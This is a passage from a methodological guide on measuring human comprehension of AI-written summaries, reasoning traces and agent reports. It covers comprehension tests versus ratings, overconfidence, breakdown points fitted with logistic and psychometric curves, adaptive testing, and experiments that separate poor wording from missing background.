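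Readers rated GPT-4's summaries and the human-written ones almost the same. The only significant difference was that the version written to be informative got lower ratings for background information. But readers of the human-written summaries scored significantly higher on the multiple-choice questions. Guo and colleagues chart the scores for each version without printing the percentages. Their counts for all seven versions together average about 54% correct, which is low for people who could look back at the text. Relying on readability formulas would have favored the wrong summaries, since all three that they tried rated GPT-4's as easier to read.

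Guo and colleagues found no significant difference in free recall, but they scored it by counting the words an answer shared with the summary, and people can repeat words they don't understand.

The study has some weaknesses. Guo and colleagues don't report checking that every summary contained the answers to the questions. If GPT-4 left out a study's methods, readers of that summary would lose points however clear the writing was. Some readers may also have been careless. The study excluded anyone with medical training, yet 134 of the responses came from people who called themselves experts on a topic, and they averaged only about 24%. Careless answers affect all seven versions, so they can't easily explain why people did better with the human-written summaries, but they could have hidden a real difference in the ratings.

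Among the 459 responses that passed stricter quality checks, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a test score about 4 to 5 percentage points higher. But a researcher who had collected only ratings would have concluded that GPT-4's summaries were about as good as the human ones.

People may better understand what models newer than GPT-4 write. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training read three health summaries written by experts. They then asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 about three other pieces of research and read AI-written summaries tailored to their questions. Their average comprehension score rose from 9.03 with the experts' summaries to 9.83 with the tailored ones, and their ratings rose on all nine qualities. The AI's writing may not have caused these gains, because the chat gave people more time with the research and the tailored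 summaries always came second.

Average ratings and average scores rose together, but the ratings did not show which readers had understood the most. No correlation between individual readers' ratings and scores was stronger than 0.08 in either direction. This evidence is limited because, with 50 people, a measured correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.20 to 0.35. Many people also got perfect scores on the tailored summaries, which left less variation in scores for the ratings to predict.

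### Reasoning traces in six formats

Developers could also ask people which of several formats helps them most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether people's preferences match their performance. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and questions that combine facts from several passages, using six formats of reasoning trace. They kept 27 of the 140 candidate problems, all of which GPT-5 solved correctly in every format. The traces averaged about four steps.

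Each of the 50 participants worked on three problems of one type and saw each problem in all six formats, in random order. For the first problem, they picked the steps that mattered most. For the second, they looked for mistakes. The researchers had planted one mistake, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the traces and none in the others. For the third, participants rated how easy each trace was to understand and how far they would rely on it. At the end, they chose the format that had helped them most overall.

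| Format | What the reader sees | Votes for most helpful | False alarms | Mistake correctly located | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | An answer, with no request for reasoning | 3 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3.66 |
| Plain chain-of-thought | Steps in order | 11 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 4.12 |
| Self-consistency | Reasoning sampled several times, with the majority answer | 0 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 3.61 |
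| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 13 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 3.62 |
| Least-to-Most | Smaller questions, answered one after another | 11 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 3.28 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template, then its use on this problem | 7 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 3.08 |

*(Results from Lim and colleagues. Five participants saw no difference in helpfulness. False alarms are correct traces in which people reported a mistake or could not decide. The location figures cover faulty traces in which people named a particular step.)*

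Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format, with 26% of the votes, but people raised false alarms on 19.2% of its correct traces, compared with 7.7% for plain chain-of-thought. Participants flagged more than 90% of the faulty traces in every format, so the main difference was in whether they could find the mistake. When they pointed to a step in a faulty trace, they chose the right one 57.1% of the time with Plan-and-Solve and 95.5% of the time with plain chain-of-thought.

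Some of these gaps rest on very few responses. Plan-and-Solve beat plain chain-of-thought by two votes, and the difference in false alarms, five against two, could easily be chance. The difference in locating mistakes is too large to dismiss as chance, but it may partly reflect the planted mistakes, which differed between formats. None of the 12 people who found the mistake in a Plan-and-Solve trace classified it correctly, compared with 10 of 21 for plain chain-of-thought, so the mistakes in the Plan-and-Solve traces may have been harder to recognize.

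People's opinions also depended on what the researchers asked. When participants rated each trace right after reading it, they rated plain chain-of-thought the easiest to understand, and they also located mistakes best in that format. But they rated Least-to-Most the second hardest to understand, even though they located mistakes second best in it. Someone who chose a format by these ratings would have rejected one of the two best for locating mistakes.

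The question about important steps had no correct answer, so Lim and colleagues measured how well participants agreed with each other. Agreement was low, with Krippendorff's alpha for the most important step ranging from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats. A visible plan barely helped people notice where the reasoning changed direction, as 60% identified such a change in Plan-and-Solve traces and 58% in plain chain-of-thought.

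The study can't show how well people understand AI outputs in general. All the traces came from one model, and the problems were short and easy enough for GPT-5 to solve in all six formats. A plan might help much more with a trace of several hundred steps than with a four-step one. The participants responded to announcements in the principal investigator's courses, so they may not resemble other users. Finding mistakes is a form of checking, so the results don't show how well participants could have summarized the traces.

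### Calculating overconfidence

To find out whether an output makes people too confident, researchers need to collect a prediction alongside the test score and subtract one from the other:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{predicted score} - \text{actual score}$$

A positive result means that the reader expected to do better than they did. The predicted score and the test score have to be on the same scale. In *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts*, for example, both ran from 0 to 5. A clarity rating of 4 out of 5 would not work, because it doesn't predict a particular test score.

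Suppose the manager and the buyer each read three reports with 12 key points. After each one, they answer, "What percentage of the key points will your summary state correctly?" They then write their summaries, and graders work out the coverage.

| Report | Manager's prediction | Manager's coverage | Gap | Buyer's prediction | Buyer's coverage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 80% | 58% | +22 | 75% | 75% | 0 |
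| Deliveries | 85% | 67% | +18 | 80% | 67% | +13 |
| Expenses | 90% | 75% | +15 | 70% | 83% | −13 |
| Average | 85% | 67% | +18 | 75% | 75% | 0 |

The manager is overconfident by 18 points on average but knows which reports were easier to understand. The buyer's overconfidence averages zero, but the buyer was most confident about the report they understood least. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* uses "absolute accuracy" for the match between judged and actual performance, and "relative accuracy" for the ability to tell better-understood texts from worse-understood ones. The average correlation of 0.24 measures relative accuracy, which doesn't show how far a judgment is from the score, as *Exploring the use of metacognitive monitoring cues following a diagram completion intervention* notes.

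It makes sense to report both kinds, along with the average gap, ignoring signs. For the buyer that average is 9 points, so the zero came from errors that cancelled out. A real study would need many more than three reports per reader to estimate relative accuracy.

Readers can predict their coverage accurately and still have serious misunderstandings. The accountant, who scored 92% on the invoice report, might have predicted 90% and looked well calibrated despite misreading the limitation on foreign currency. To address this, researchers can also ask, "How likely is it that you have correctly understood the conclusion and the main qualification?" If 20 readers answer 85% on average and only 11 of them (55%) are right, the group is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

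The Brier score is the squared difference between a person's stated probability of having understood correctly and the result, which is 1 if they did and 0 if they did not. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score most. Someone who is 90% sure and wrong scores 0.81, while someone who is 60% sure and wrong scores 0.36.

Researchers should ask people to predict their test results after they read the output but before they write their summaries, because writing a summary can alert them to gaps in their understanding that they would otherwise miss. Asking for a prediction is unlikely to distort the test. Ariel, Karpicke and colleagues (2021) found that asking students to judge their learning usually didn't improve comprehension, though it did when students had to recall the material first. Readers need to know what kind of test to expect, because otherwise a wrong prediction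 may only show that they imagined an easier one. Showing everyone the same sample question about an unrelated output is enough.

Measuring overconfidence is especially useful when comparing a model's report with a human-written version. In the invented example, people scored 55% on the model's report and 80% on the human version. If both groups had predicted they would score 85%, the model's readers would have been overconfident by 30 points and the human version's readers by 5. Yet the two groups might have rated their reports equally clear, as happened with the medical summaries.

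### What ratings are still good for

Ratings are the right tool for finding out how people experience an output. Managers who find an agent's reports tedious may stop reading them, even if they would do well on a comprehension test. Ratings of trust also help researchers judge how much a misunderstanding matters, because misunderstanding a report is more dangerous for a reader who would act on it the same day than for one who wouldn't rely on it.

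Low ratings are probably more informative than high ones. Someone who complains that a paragraph made no sense has noticed a problem, and their comment may point to the sentence that caused it. The complaints about dense writing from people who tried early versions of Claude Fable 5 are useful in this way.

Ratings can also help researchers decide what to test. If they have 60 reports and can afford to test 20, they could choose the ten with the lowest ratings and ten at random from the rest. The random ten matter because a report that everyone finds clear may still contain a sentence that most people misread.

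## Finding the point where understanding breaks down

Suppose nine in ten managers understand an agent's reports on small jobs, but only one in ten understands its reports on large ones. Somewhere in between, the managers can no longer supervise the agent, and their company would want to know where. The breakdown point is the level of complexity, or the capability score, at which the share of readers who reach the pass mark falls below a stated threshold, such as 50% or 80%. To find it, researchers test readers on outputs at several levels of complexity or capability, fit a curve to the share who pass at each level, and see where the curve crosses the threshold.

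### One set of scores, several breakdown points

Research on foreign-language reading shows how much the answer depends on the definition. Webb, Pellicer-Sánchez and Wang (2025), in *Lexical Coverage and Reading Comprehension Revisited*, gave 94 advanced learners of English a 621-word story. In three of the four versions, made-up words replaced 2%, 5% or 10% of the real ones. Each person read one version, then answered 14 multiple-choice questions without looking back. Earlier studies had used pass marks of 55%, 70% and 85%, so Webb and colleagues applied all three to the same scores:

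| Made-up words | Scored 55% or more | Scored 70% or more | Scored 85% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 22 (95%) | 21 of 22 (95%) | 20 of 22 (91%) |
| 2% | 25 of 28 (89%) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 17 of 28 (61%) |
| 5% | 21 of 22 (95%) | 18 of 22 (82%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |
| 10% | 19 of 22 (86%) | 13 of 22 (59%) | 5 of 22 (23%) |

If 80% of readers have to pass, a pass mark of 55% gives no breakdown point in this range. A pass mark of 70% puts the breakdown point between 5% and 10% made-up words, and a pass mark of 85% puts it below 2%. If only half the readers have to pass, a pass mark of 70% gives no breakdown point in this range either, and a pass mark of 85% puts it between 2% and 5%.

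Some common rules of thumb depend on choices like these. Language teachers often hear that readers need to know 95% or 98% of the words in a text. According to *The Percentage of Words Known in a Text and Reading Comprehension* (Schmitt, Jiang and Grabe, 2011), the 95% figure came from a study with a pass mark of 55%, the lowest passing grade at the University of Haifa. The 98% figure came from a study that required 12 correct answers out of 14. When Schmitt and colleagues tested 661 learners in eight countries, comprehension rose more or less steadily as people knew more of the words, with no sudden improvement at any percentage. A breakdown point may therefore only mark where a gradual decline in comprehension crosses a threshold that someone chose.

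The point where understanding breaks down depends on the reader as much as on the pass mark. Five of the 22 people who read the version with the most made-up words still scored at least 85%, so a single breakdown point for the whole group would have been wrong for them.

Research on AI agents shows that the choice between 50% and 80% passing also makes a large difference. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated how long 170 tasks take skilled people, then found the task length at which each agent succeeds half the time. The length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter. *BRIDGE* (2026) found a ratio of about three, with the best models it tested reaching roughly two hours at 50% and 40 minutes at 80%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explains that we would expect a ratio of three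 if an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, because an agent with an 80% chance of getting through one stretch has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of getting through three of the same length. Nobody knows which ratio applies to readers, so researchers should measure both points instead of deriving one from the other.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher tests reports with 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 linked claims. At each level, a different group of 60 people read one report each. As the number of claims rises, the share of readers who pass falls from 93% to 85%, 62%, 30% and 12%.

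The 50% point clearly lies between 20 and 40 claims. To estimate it from all five results, the researcher changes both scales so that the results fall close to a straight line. The number of claims becomes its base-2 logarithm, so that each doubling counts as one step. The pass rate *p* becomes its log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Percentages can't follow a straight line for long because they have to stay between 0 and 100, but log-odds have no such limits.

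| Claims | log₂ of claims | Pass rate | Odds of passing | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.32 | 93% | 13.3 | 2.59 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 85% | 5.67 | 1.73 |
| 20 | 4.32 | 62% | 1.63 | 0.49 |
| 40 | 5.32 | 30% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| 80 | 6.32 | 12% | 0.14 | −1.99 |

The best-fitting line passes through the averages of the two columns, which are 4.32 for the logarithm and 0.39 for the log-odds. For the slope, the researcher multiplies each log-odds by its distance from the middle level, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the squared distances, which is 10:

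$$\frac{(-2)(2.59) + (-1)(1.73) + (0)(0.49) + (1)(-0.85) + (2)(-1.99)}{10} = -1.17$$

The line is therefore

$$\text{log-odds} = 0.39 - 1.17 \times (\log_2 \text{claims} - 4.32)$$

Each time the number of claims doubles, the odds of passing fall by about 69%. A pass rate of 50% means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, while 80% means odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.39. Solving for the number of claims gives

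$$\text{50\% point: } \log_2 \text{claims} = 4.32 + \frac{0.39}{1.17} \approx 4.65, \quad 2^{4.65} \approx 25$$

$$\text{80\% point: } \log_2 \text{claims} = 4.32 + \frac{0.39 - 1.39}{1.17} \approx 3.47, \quad 2^{3.47} \approx 11$$

An agent's reports could contain about 25 claims if only half the readers need to understand them, but only about 11 if four in five must. The same line puts the 95% point at about 4 claims, but the researcher shouldn't report that number, because every report tested contained more claims. Kwa and colleagues likewise say they could not confidently measure the length of task that agents can complete 95% of the time.

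### How precise is the answer?

Another 60 readers per level would have given slightly different pass rates. With *n* readers, the standard error of a log-odds is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

This error is 0.27 for the reports with 20 claims and 0.51 for those with 5, where only four people failed. Carrying these errors through the formulas for the line (the delta method) gives a standard error of 0.14 doublings for the 50% point and 0.19 for the 80% point. The 95% intervals are about 21 to 30 claims for the 50% point and about 9 to 14 for the 80% point.

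The delta method assumes that the estimates are normally distributed. According to CRAN's *Package {MixedPsy}*, a manual for software that fits these curves, the delta method can give the wrong interval, and a bootstrap is slower but more reliable. A bootstrap simulates repeating the study. For the 20-claim reports, a computer draws 60 imaginary readers who each have a 62% chance of passing. It does the same at the other levels, refits the curve and records both breakdown points. *Segmenting surface boundaries using luminance cues* used this method with 100 or 200 simulated datasets. *Stereoscopic Vision in the Absence of the Lateral Occipital Cortex* ran 10,000 simulations from a fitted curve and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

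In 1 or 2% of simulated datasets, all 60 readers of the shortest reports would pass. The log-odds would then be infinite, making it impossible to draw the line. Maximum likelihood avoids this by choosing the curve that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. With 56, 51, 37, 18 and 7 passes, it gives breakdown points of 25 and 12 claims, close to the simpler method's estimates.

Intervals shrink slowly as the number of readers grows. Quadrupling the number of readers from 60 to 240 per level would narrow the interval for the 50% point from 21–30 to 23–28.

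The number of reports matters too. Suppose the 60 readers at each level share five reports, with 12 people reading each one. If one report happens to be confusing, all 12 of its readers are affected. With a correlation of just 0.1 between readers of the same report, the 60 results contain about as much information as 29 independent ones:

$$\frac{60}{1 + (12 - 1) \times 0.1} \approx 29$$

The interval widens to 19–33. Twenty reports with three readers each would give as much information as 50 independent results, but experts would have to write key points for four times as many reports.

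A bootstrap can account for this by keeping related results together. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight AI models on 120 tasks and kept each task's eight results together when resampling. Success fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks to the longest, with an interval of 29 to 58. Kwa and colleagues resampled whole families of similar tasks, then the tasks within each family, then the attempts at each task.

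### Guesses and lapses

The straight line assumes that nearly everyone passes if a report is easy enough and nearly everyone fails if it is hard enough. In practice, some people pass by guessing and others fail because their attention wandered. Psychologists who study perception have long had the same problem, and they use a curve called the psychometric function, which relates performance to the strength of a stimulus. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, write it as

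$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1 - \gamma - \lambda)\,F(x)$$

Here, *F* is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, which in the worked example falls as the number of claims *x* rises. The guess rate *γ* is the share of people who would pass however hard the report was, and the no-text baseline estimates it. The lapse rate *λ* is the share who would fail however easy the report was, perhaps because they misunderstood the instructions.

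If 5% of the readers in the worked example guess successfully and 3% lapse, the fitted curve becomes about a fifth steeper, but the breakdown points stay near 25 and 12 claims. Guessing matters much more when the questions are predictable. If 30% of people can pass without reading the report, a pass rate of 50% corresponds to an *F* of (0.5 − 0.3)/0.7, or 0.29. The researcher should then also report where *F* falls to 0.5, because many of the people who pass could have done so without reading the report.

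A few lapses can distort the curve badly. In Wichmann and Hill's illustration, someone makes about 50 attempts to detect a visual signal at each of six strengths, with no mistakes at the highest. Then they blink, miss one signal at that strength and guess wrong, which lowers their success rate there from 100% to 98%. If the fitted curve doesn't allow for lapses, this single error cuts its slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If it allows any lapse rate from 0 to 6%, the slope is 1.062, almost the same as before the blink.

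Wichmann and Hill concluded that letting the lapse rate vary nearly eliminates the bias. Nicolaas Prins of the University of Mississippi repeated their work and disagreed, finding that both the threshold and the slope remained systematically wrong. Part of the difficulty is that the data may contain almost no information about lapses. This happens when few or no trials are at levels where performance is near its ceiling, according to the documentation for the Palamedes Toolbox, another program for fitting these curves. A comprehension study should therefore include some reports, with perhaps two or three claims each, that any attentive reader would understand, even though they provide almost no information about where understanding breaks down.

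### Gradual decline or sudden drop?

The data in the worked example are consistent with a steady decline in understanding on the log-odds scale. The four successive drops are 0.9, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.1, and with 60 readers per level, differences this small could easily be chance. The decline looks more sudden in percentage points, where understanding falls by 8 points from 5 to 10 claims and by 32 from 20 to 40, because S-shaped curves are always steepest in the middle.

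Segmented regression is a way to test for a real change. It fits two straight lines that meet at an unknown break *c*:

$$\text{log-odds} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z + \beta_2 (z - c)_+$$

Here *z* is the base-2 logarithm of the number of claims, and the last bracket equals zero before the break and *z* − *c* after it. The slope is *β*₁ before the break and *β*₁ + *β*₂ after it. Muggeo (2008) demonstrates the method in *segmented* using the share of babies born with Down syndrome at different maternal ages. The log-odds of Down syndrome hardly change until the mother is about 31, then rise by 0.26 per year of age. The 95% interval for the break is 29.7 to 32.5 years.

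The ordinary test of whether *β*₂ differs from zero is misleading because the software has already searched for the place where a break looks most convincing. Muggeo warns that such tests detect a nonexistent break three to five times as often as they should. The Davies test corrects for the search by trying several possible breaks and adjusting the p-value of the strongest result. To choose between one break and several, Muggeo suggests the BIC, a score that penalizes a model for each extra parameter.

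These lines can change slope but can't jump from one level to another. Muggeo's 2026 release of *segmented* can also fit steps, where the level changes all at once. Suppose the pass rates had been 93%, 92%, 90%, 30% and 12%. The rate clearly falls between 20 and 40 claims, but the researcher couldn't tell from these data whether it drops suddenly at 30 claims or declines steeply across that range. To find out, the researcher would need to test reports with, say, 24, 28 and 34 claims. Five levels are too few in any case, since a broken line has four parameters and could fit almost any five results. Eight or ten levels would be more sensible.

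Lapses can also look like a break. If 7% of people fail every report, the pass rate can't rise above 93%. The log-odds then level off for easy reports, and the software finds a bend that doesn't reflect a change in readers' understanding. It is best to allow for lapses before testing for a break.

A group's pass rate can decline smoothly even when each person's understanding collapses all at once. Suppose each reader has a personal limit and passes every report below it but fails every report above it. If 7% of readers have limits below 5 claims, 8% between 5 and 10, 23% between 10 and 20, 32% between 20 and 40, 18% between 40 and 80, and 12% above 80, the pass rates will be exactly those in the worked example. To tell whether individuals decline gradually or suddenly, the researcher has to give the same people reports at several levels.

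It's also possible for a small change in clarity to move the breakdown point a long way. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple model of AI agents that fail a task if they get any step wrong. The same reasoning applies to a reader who has to follow every link in a chain of claims to reach the right conclusion. If the chance of misreading each link is *ε*, the longest chain that a share *q* of readers can follow is

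$$n = \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1 - \epsilon)}$$

If readers have a 2% chance of misreading each link, half of them can follow a chain of 34 links, and halving that chance to 1% raises the length to 69. Real readers can notice that something doesn't fit and go back, so the formula underestimates how many links they can follow. But it shows how two models whose sentences seem almost equally clear could have very different breakdown points.

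### Adaptive testing

The 60 people who read the shortest reports in the worked example contributed little to the estimate of the 50% point, since almost all of them passed. Adaptive testing concentrates on difficulty levels where the result is harder to predict. In the simplest version, called a staircase, each pass makes the next report harder and each failure makes it easier, so the difficulty hovers around the 50% point. If the difficulty rises only after two passes in a row, it settles where the chance of two passes is 50%, a pass rate of 70.7% on each report.

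Bayesian methods use all the results so far. QUEST, the best known, starts with a probability for each possible breakdown point and updates these probabilities after every response. Suppose the researcher thinks the 50% point is equally likely to be 12.5, 25 or 50 claims, and assumes the slope from the worked example. A reader gets a report with 25 claims and fails. The chance of failing was 76% if the true value is 12.5, 50% if it is 25, and 24% if it is 50. Dividing each chance by the sum of all three gives new probabilities of 51%, 33% and 16%. The average of the three values on the logarithmic scale, weighted by these probabilities, is now about 20 claims, so the next reader gets a report of roughly that length.

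QUEST assumes that the slope is already known. A newer version, QUEST+, estimates both the threshold and the slope, and chooses the level that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. In *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations in visual discrimination* (Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye, 2022), participants made 180 to 184 judgments of images at fixed levels, up to 150 with a staircase, and 64 with QUEST+. The 64 came from earlier simulations, but other simulations suggested that an accurate slope takes at least 200. Jones, Kalwarowsky and colleagues (2015) also say, in *Optimizing the rapid measurement of detection thresholds in infants*, that measuring a whole curve accurately usually takes hundreds of trials.

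A person can judge the size of a disk in a few seconds, but can't read and summarize 64 reports in an hour or read the same report twice as if it were new. The sequence therefore has to run across people, with each reader's result helping to choose the next reader's report. This estimates the group's breakdown point but not any individual's. Someone also has to grade each summary before the next reader starts, so working in batches is more practical.

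The researcher will rarely have a report with exactly the number of claims the method calls for. *Rapid Estimation of Gustatory Sensitivity Thresholds with SIAM and QUEST* dealt with a similar problem, because only certain concentrations of each taste had been prepared. The procedure picked the closest available concentration and had a rule to avoid giving people the same sample twice in a row. A researcher could do the same with a bank of reports with known numbers of claims.

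Careless readers are a bigger problem for adaptive tests, because one careless failure also affects which reports come next. *Psychophysics with children* (Manning, Jones and colleagues, 2018) compared QUEST, a staircase and fixed levels in children aged 6 to 9 and adults, who judged which of two patterns of dots was moving faster. Each procedure included 16 very easy trials to detect inattention. In simulations, lapses most biased the thresholds taken directly from QUEST or from the turning points of the staircase. Fitting a whole curve to the responses afterwards reduced this bias. Manning and colleagues also found that thresholds from different procedures were not directly comparable, so a study of several AI models should use the same procedure for all of them.

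A reasonable plan is to start with ten readers at each of the five levels, test most of the remaining readers between 10 and 40 claims, and then fit the whole curve. Evenly spread levels are better for finding out whether the decline is sudden, because adaptive methods collect little data away from the threshold.

### Separating readers from texts

A low pass rate may mean that the reports were hard or that the readers knew little about the subject. If each person reads several reports and each report has several readers, a mixed-effects model can estimate both:

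$$\text{log-odds}_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_2(\text{claims}_j) + r_i + t_j$$

This gives the log-odds that reader *i* passes report *j*. The term *r* is how much better or worse the reader does than the average reader, and *t* is how much easier or harder the report is than its number of claims would suggest. The model treats both as random draws and estimates how widely they vary.

Moscatelli, Mezzetti and Lacquaniti (2012), in *Modeling psychophysical data at the population-level*, compared a mixed-effects model with the older practice of fitting a separate curve to each person's data and then analyzing the results. Both gave similar estimates, but the mixed-effects model was more likely to detect a real effect. It is also the only practical option when each person reads just four or five reports, which is too few to fit a separate curve.

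Item-response models leave out the number of claims and estimate each report's difficulty from the results alone:

$$\text{log-odds}_{ij} = \theta_i - \delta_j$$

Here *θ* is the reader's ability and *δ* is the report's difficulty. Epoch AI's index works similarly, with AI models in place of readers and benchmarks in place of reports. An item-response model is useful for finding a report that is much harder than others of the same length. But to express the breakdown point as a number of claims, the researcher has to relate a report's difficulty to the number of claims in it. Kwa and colleagues similarly measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, instead of inferring it from agents' successes and failures.

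Differences between readers can move the breakdown point a lot. With the slope from the worked example, the 50% point is about 46 claims for a reader whose log-odds are 1 higher than average and about 14 for one whose log-odds are 1 lower. A mixed-effects model also gives two 80% points that are easy to confuse: the level at which a typical reader has an 80% chance of passing, and the level at which 80% of all readers pass. The second is lower because that 80% includes weaker readers, and it is the one a company needs when deciding how long its agents' reports should be.

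### Capability on the horizontal axis

The same analysis can show whether people understand stronger models less well. Suppose five models with scores from 130 to 170 on Epoch AI's index all report on the same tasks, and 60 people read each model's reports. The numbers are again invented:

| Capability score | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who pass | 84% | 80% | 73% | 66% | 57% |

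A straight line fitted to the log-odds gives an 80% point at a score of 139 and a 50% point at 179. No model in the study scores above 170, so the 50% point is an extrapolation. Its interval, calculated with Fieller's method for ratios with an uncertain denominator, runs from 168 to 212. This interval is too narrow because it accounts only for chance variation in which readers took part, and the choice of models affects the estimate at least as much.

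Five models give only five points on the graph, however many people read their reports, so one model can shift the result considerably. If the strongest model had written more clearly than its predecessor, as Claude Opus 5.5 seems to do, and 75% of readers had passed instead of 57%, the 50% point would have risen from 179 to 213.

Models from the same developer are not independent observations, because they may share training data, training methods and writing habits. If three of the five models are Claude models and the two weakest come from another company, the slope may mostly reflect the difference between the two companies' writing styles. Resampling whole families of models would be the right way to account for this, but two or three families provide too little variation to measure.

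Kwa and colleagues trust the trend across models more than the figure for any one model, because all their agents attempted the same tasks and an unusually hard set would have lowered every agent's result. A comprehension study that gives every model the same tasks has the same advantage, but only for errors that the models share. A house style affects only one developer's models, so it can distort the trend.

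Extrapolating the curve to stronger models is riskier still, because the logistic curve behind the log-odds is one of several that could be used. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which uses thousands of workers' evaluations to forecast how well AI will do people's jobs, repeats its forecast with a different S-shaped curve, the complementary log-log. When fitted to the invented results above, both curves come within about one percentage point of every pass rate, so the data give no reason to prefer either one. But the logistic curve predicts that the pass rate will fall to 20% at a score of 219, while the complementary log-log curve predicts that this will happen at 240.

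The relationship between capability and comprehension may also change. Clark and colleagues argue that training for capability doesn't by itself make writing readable. If they are right, the effect of a higher capability score on comprehension depends on what else developers train for. Stronger models will also take on work that no current model can do, and reports on that work may be hard to understand for new reasons. Kwa and colleagues used 12 frontier models released over six years, and their forecast of when agents would manage month-long tasks still spanned three years. Five models released within a year or so would support a much weaker forecast.

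### How a false breakdown arises

A falling pass rate can also come from the way the researcher runs the test:

| Cause | Why pass rates fall | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | People read the longest reports last, or tire partway through them | Reports of the same complexity get lower scores later in the session |
| Time limit | Longer reports take longer to read and summarize | Many readers use all their time, summaries stop abruptly, and people miss mostly the claims near the end |
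| Faulty answer key | Experts make more mistakes when listing the key points of complicated reports | Failures cluster on a few reports, and careful readers give the same "wrong" account of the same sentence |
| Floor effect | The test is so hard that almost nobody can pass | Pass rates stop falling and match those of the no-text group, while average coverage still differs between reports |

Fatigue is the easiest of these to prevent. Paire and colleagues varied the order of their three procedures across participants, then compared the first, second and third blocks of trials to see whether people had improved with practice. Researchers can likewise give each reader the reports in random order. If readers do well on 40-claim reports that come first and badly on those that come fourth, the session is too long.

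The effect of a time limit can be harder to spot, because readers may skim from the start instead of running out of time. Researchers can test for this directly by giving a small group unlimited time. If the 50% point moves from 25 claims to 40, the original study measured how much people can understand in the time allowed.

When almost nobody passes (a floor effect), a researcher may report that understanding has collapsed even though readers fell just below the pass mark. If average coverage falls from 72% to 66%, the pass rate could fall from more than half to almost nothing, so coverage belongs on the same graph as the pass rate. Readers may also understand one model's reports much better than another's, even if almost nobody passes the test on either.

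The pass mark can make understanding seem to break down when it hasn't, because longer reports usually have more key points. Suppose a reader has a 65% chance of stating each key point correctly, whatever the length of the report, and ignore the separate requirements about the conclusion and the main qualification. The chance of reaching 70% coverage is 43% with five key points, 35% with twelve and about 21% with eighty. The pass rate halves even though the reader understands each point equally well, because scoring above 65% by luck is less likely when there are more points. A fixed word limit makes the problem worse, since a reader needs 56 of the eighty key points to pass and nobody can state that many in 150 words. The researcher can avoid both problems by grading the same number of key points at every level, such as the five that the most experts included, and telling readers to concentrate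 on what a colleague would need to know.

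## Telling poor wording from ideas that are too hard

In the worked example, half of a company's managers stop understanding an agent's reports at about 25 claims. The right fix depends on the cause. If the writing is poor, the developer can train the model to write better, or someone can edit the reports. If the managers lack background, a page of definitions may be enough. If the ideas are too hard for these readers, neither better writing nor definitions will help, and the company will have to give the agent smaller jobs or supervise it in some other way. The breakdown point can be the same in all three cases, so finding the cause takes a further experiment.

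### Changing the wording and the background separately

The researcher starts with reports just beyond the breakdown point, such as the 40-claim reports that only 30% of readers understood. A writer rewords each report in plain language without changing its claims. The researcher also writes a one-page briefing on the terms and facts that the reports take for granted. Each reader gets the original or the reworded report, with or without the briefing, which makes four groups. Readers without the briefing first read an unrelated text of the same length, so that all four groups start equally tired.

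Each row below is an invented result, showing the share of readers who reach the pass mark:

| Original | Plain wording | Original with briefing | Plain wording with briefing | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72% | 34% | 75% | Poor wording |
| 30% | 33% | 68% | 72% | Missing background |
| 30% | 40% | 42% | 75% | Both |
| 30% | 33% | 34% | 37% | Perhaps the ideas themselves |

When both causes are at work, plain wording alone adds 10 points and the briefing alone adds 12, but together they add 45. Each remedy does little alone because readers need to know the terms and also be able to follow the sentences. A researcher who tried only one remedy would wrongly conclude that it hardly matters.

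If nothing helps, the ideas may be too hard. But the plain version may also be no plainer than the original, the briefing may be too short, or the test may be too strict for anyone to pass. Testing specialists on the original reports narrows down the cause. If 85% of them pass, the test is fair and people can understand the content, but only if they know far more than a one-page briefing can teach. *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution*, a pilot study of consent forms, lists working memory among the abilities that reading draws on, and a briefing can't enlarge that either.

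Keeping the content constant is hard. The plain version of the invoice sentence, "The script never compares foreign-currency invoices with purchase orders", makes the same claim as the original. If the writer adds "so it can't catch an overcharge in euros", the new version contains an extra claim, which readers of the original had to work out for themselves. If the writer adds a definition of "purchase order", the rewrite now includes part of the briefing. Either addition might be good editing, but if readers then do better, we can't tell whether the wording or the added content helped them. As with the human-written control, someone other than the writer should check that the claims match.

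The experiment also needs many readers unless the effects are large. With 60 people in each group, a jump from 30% to 72% is easy to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would require about 350 people in each group.

### Contracts in plain English

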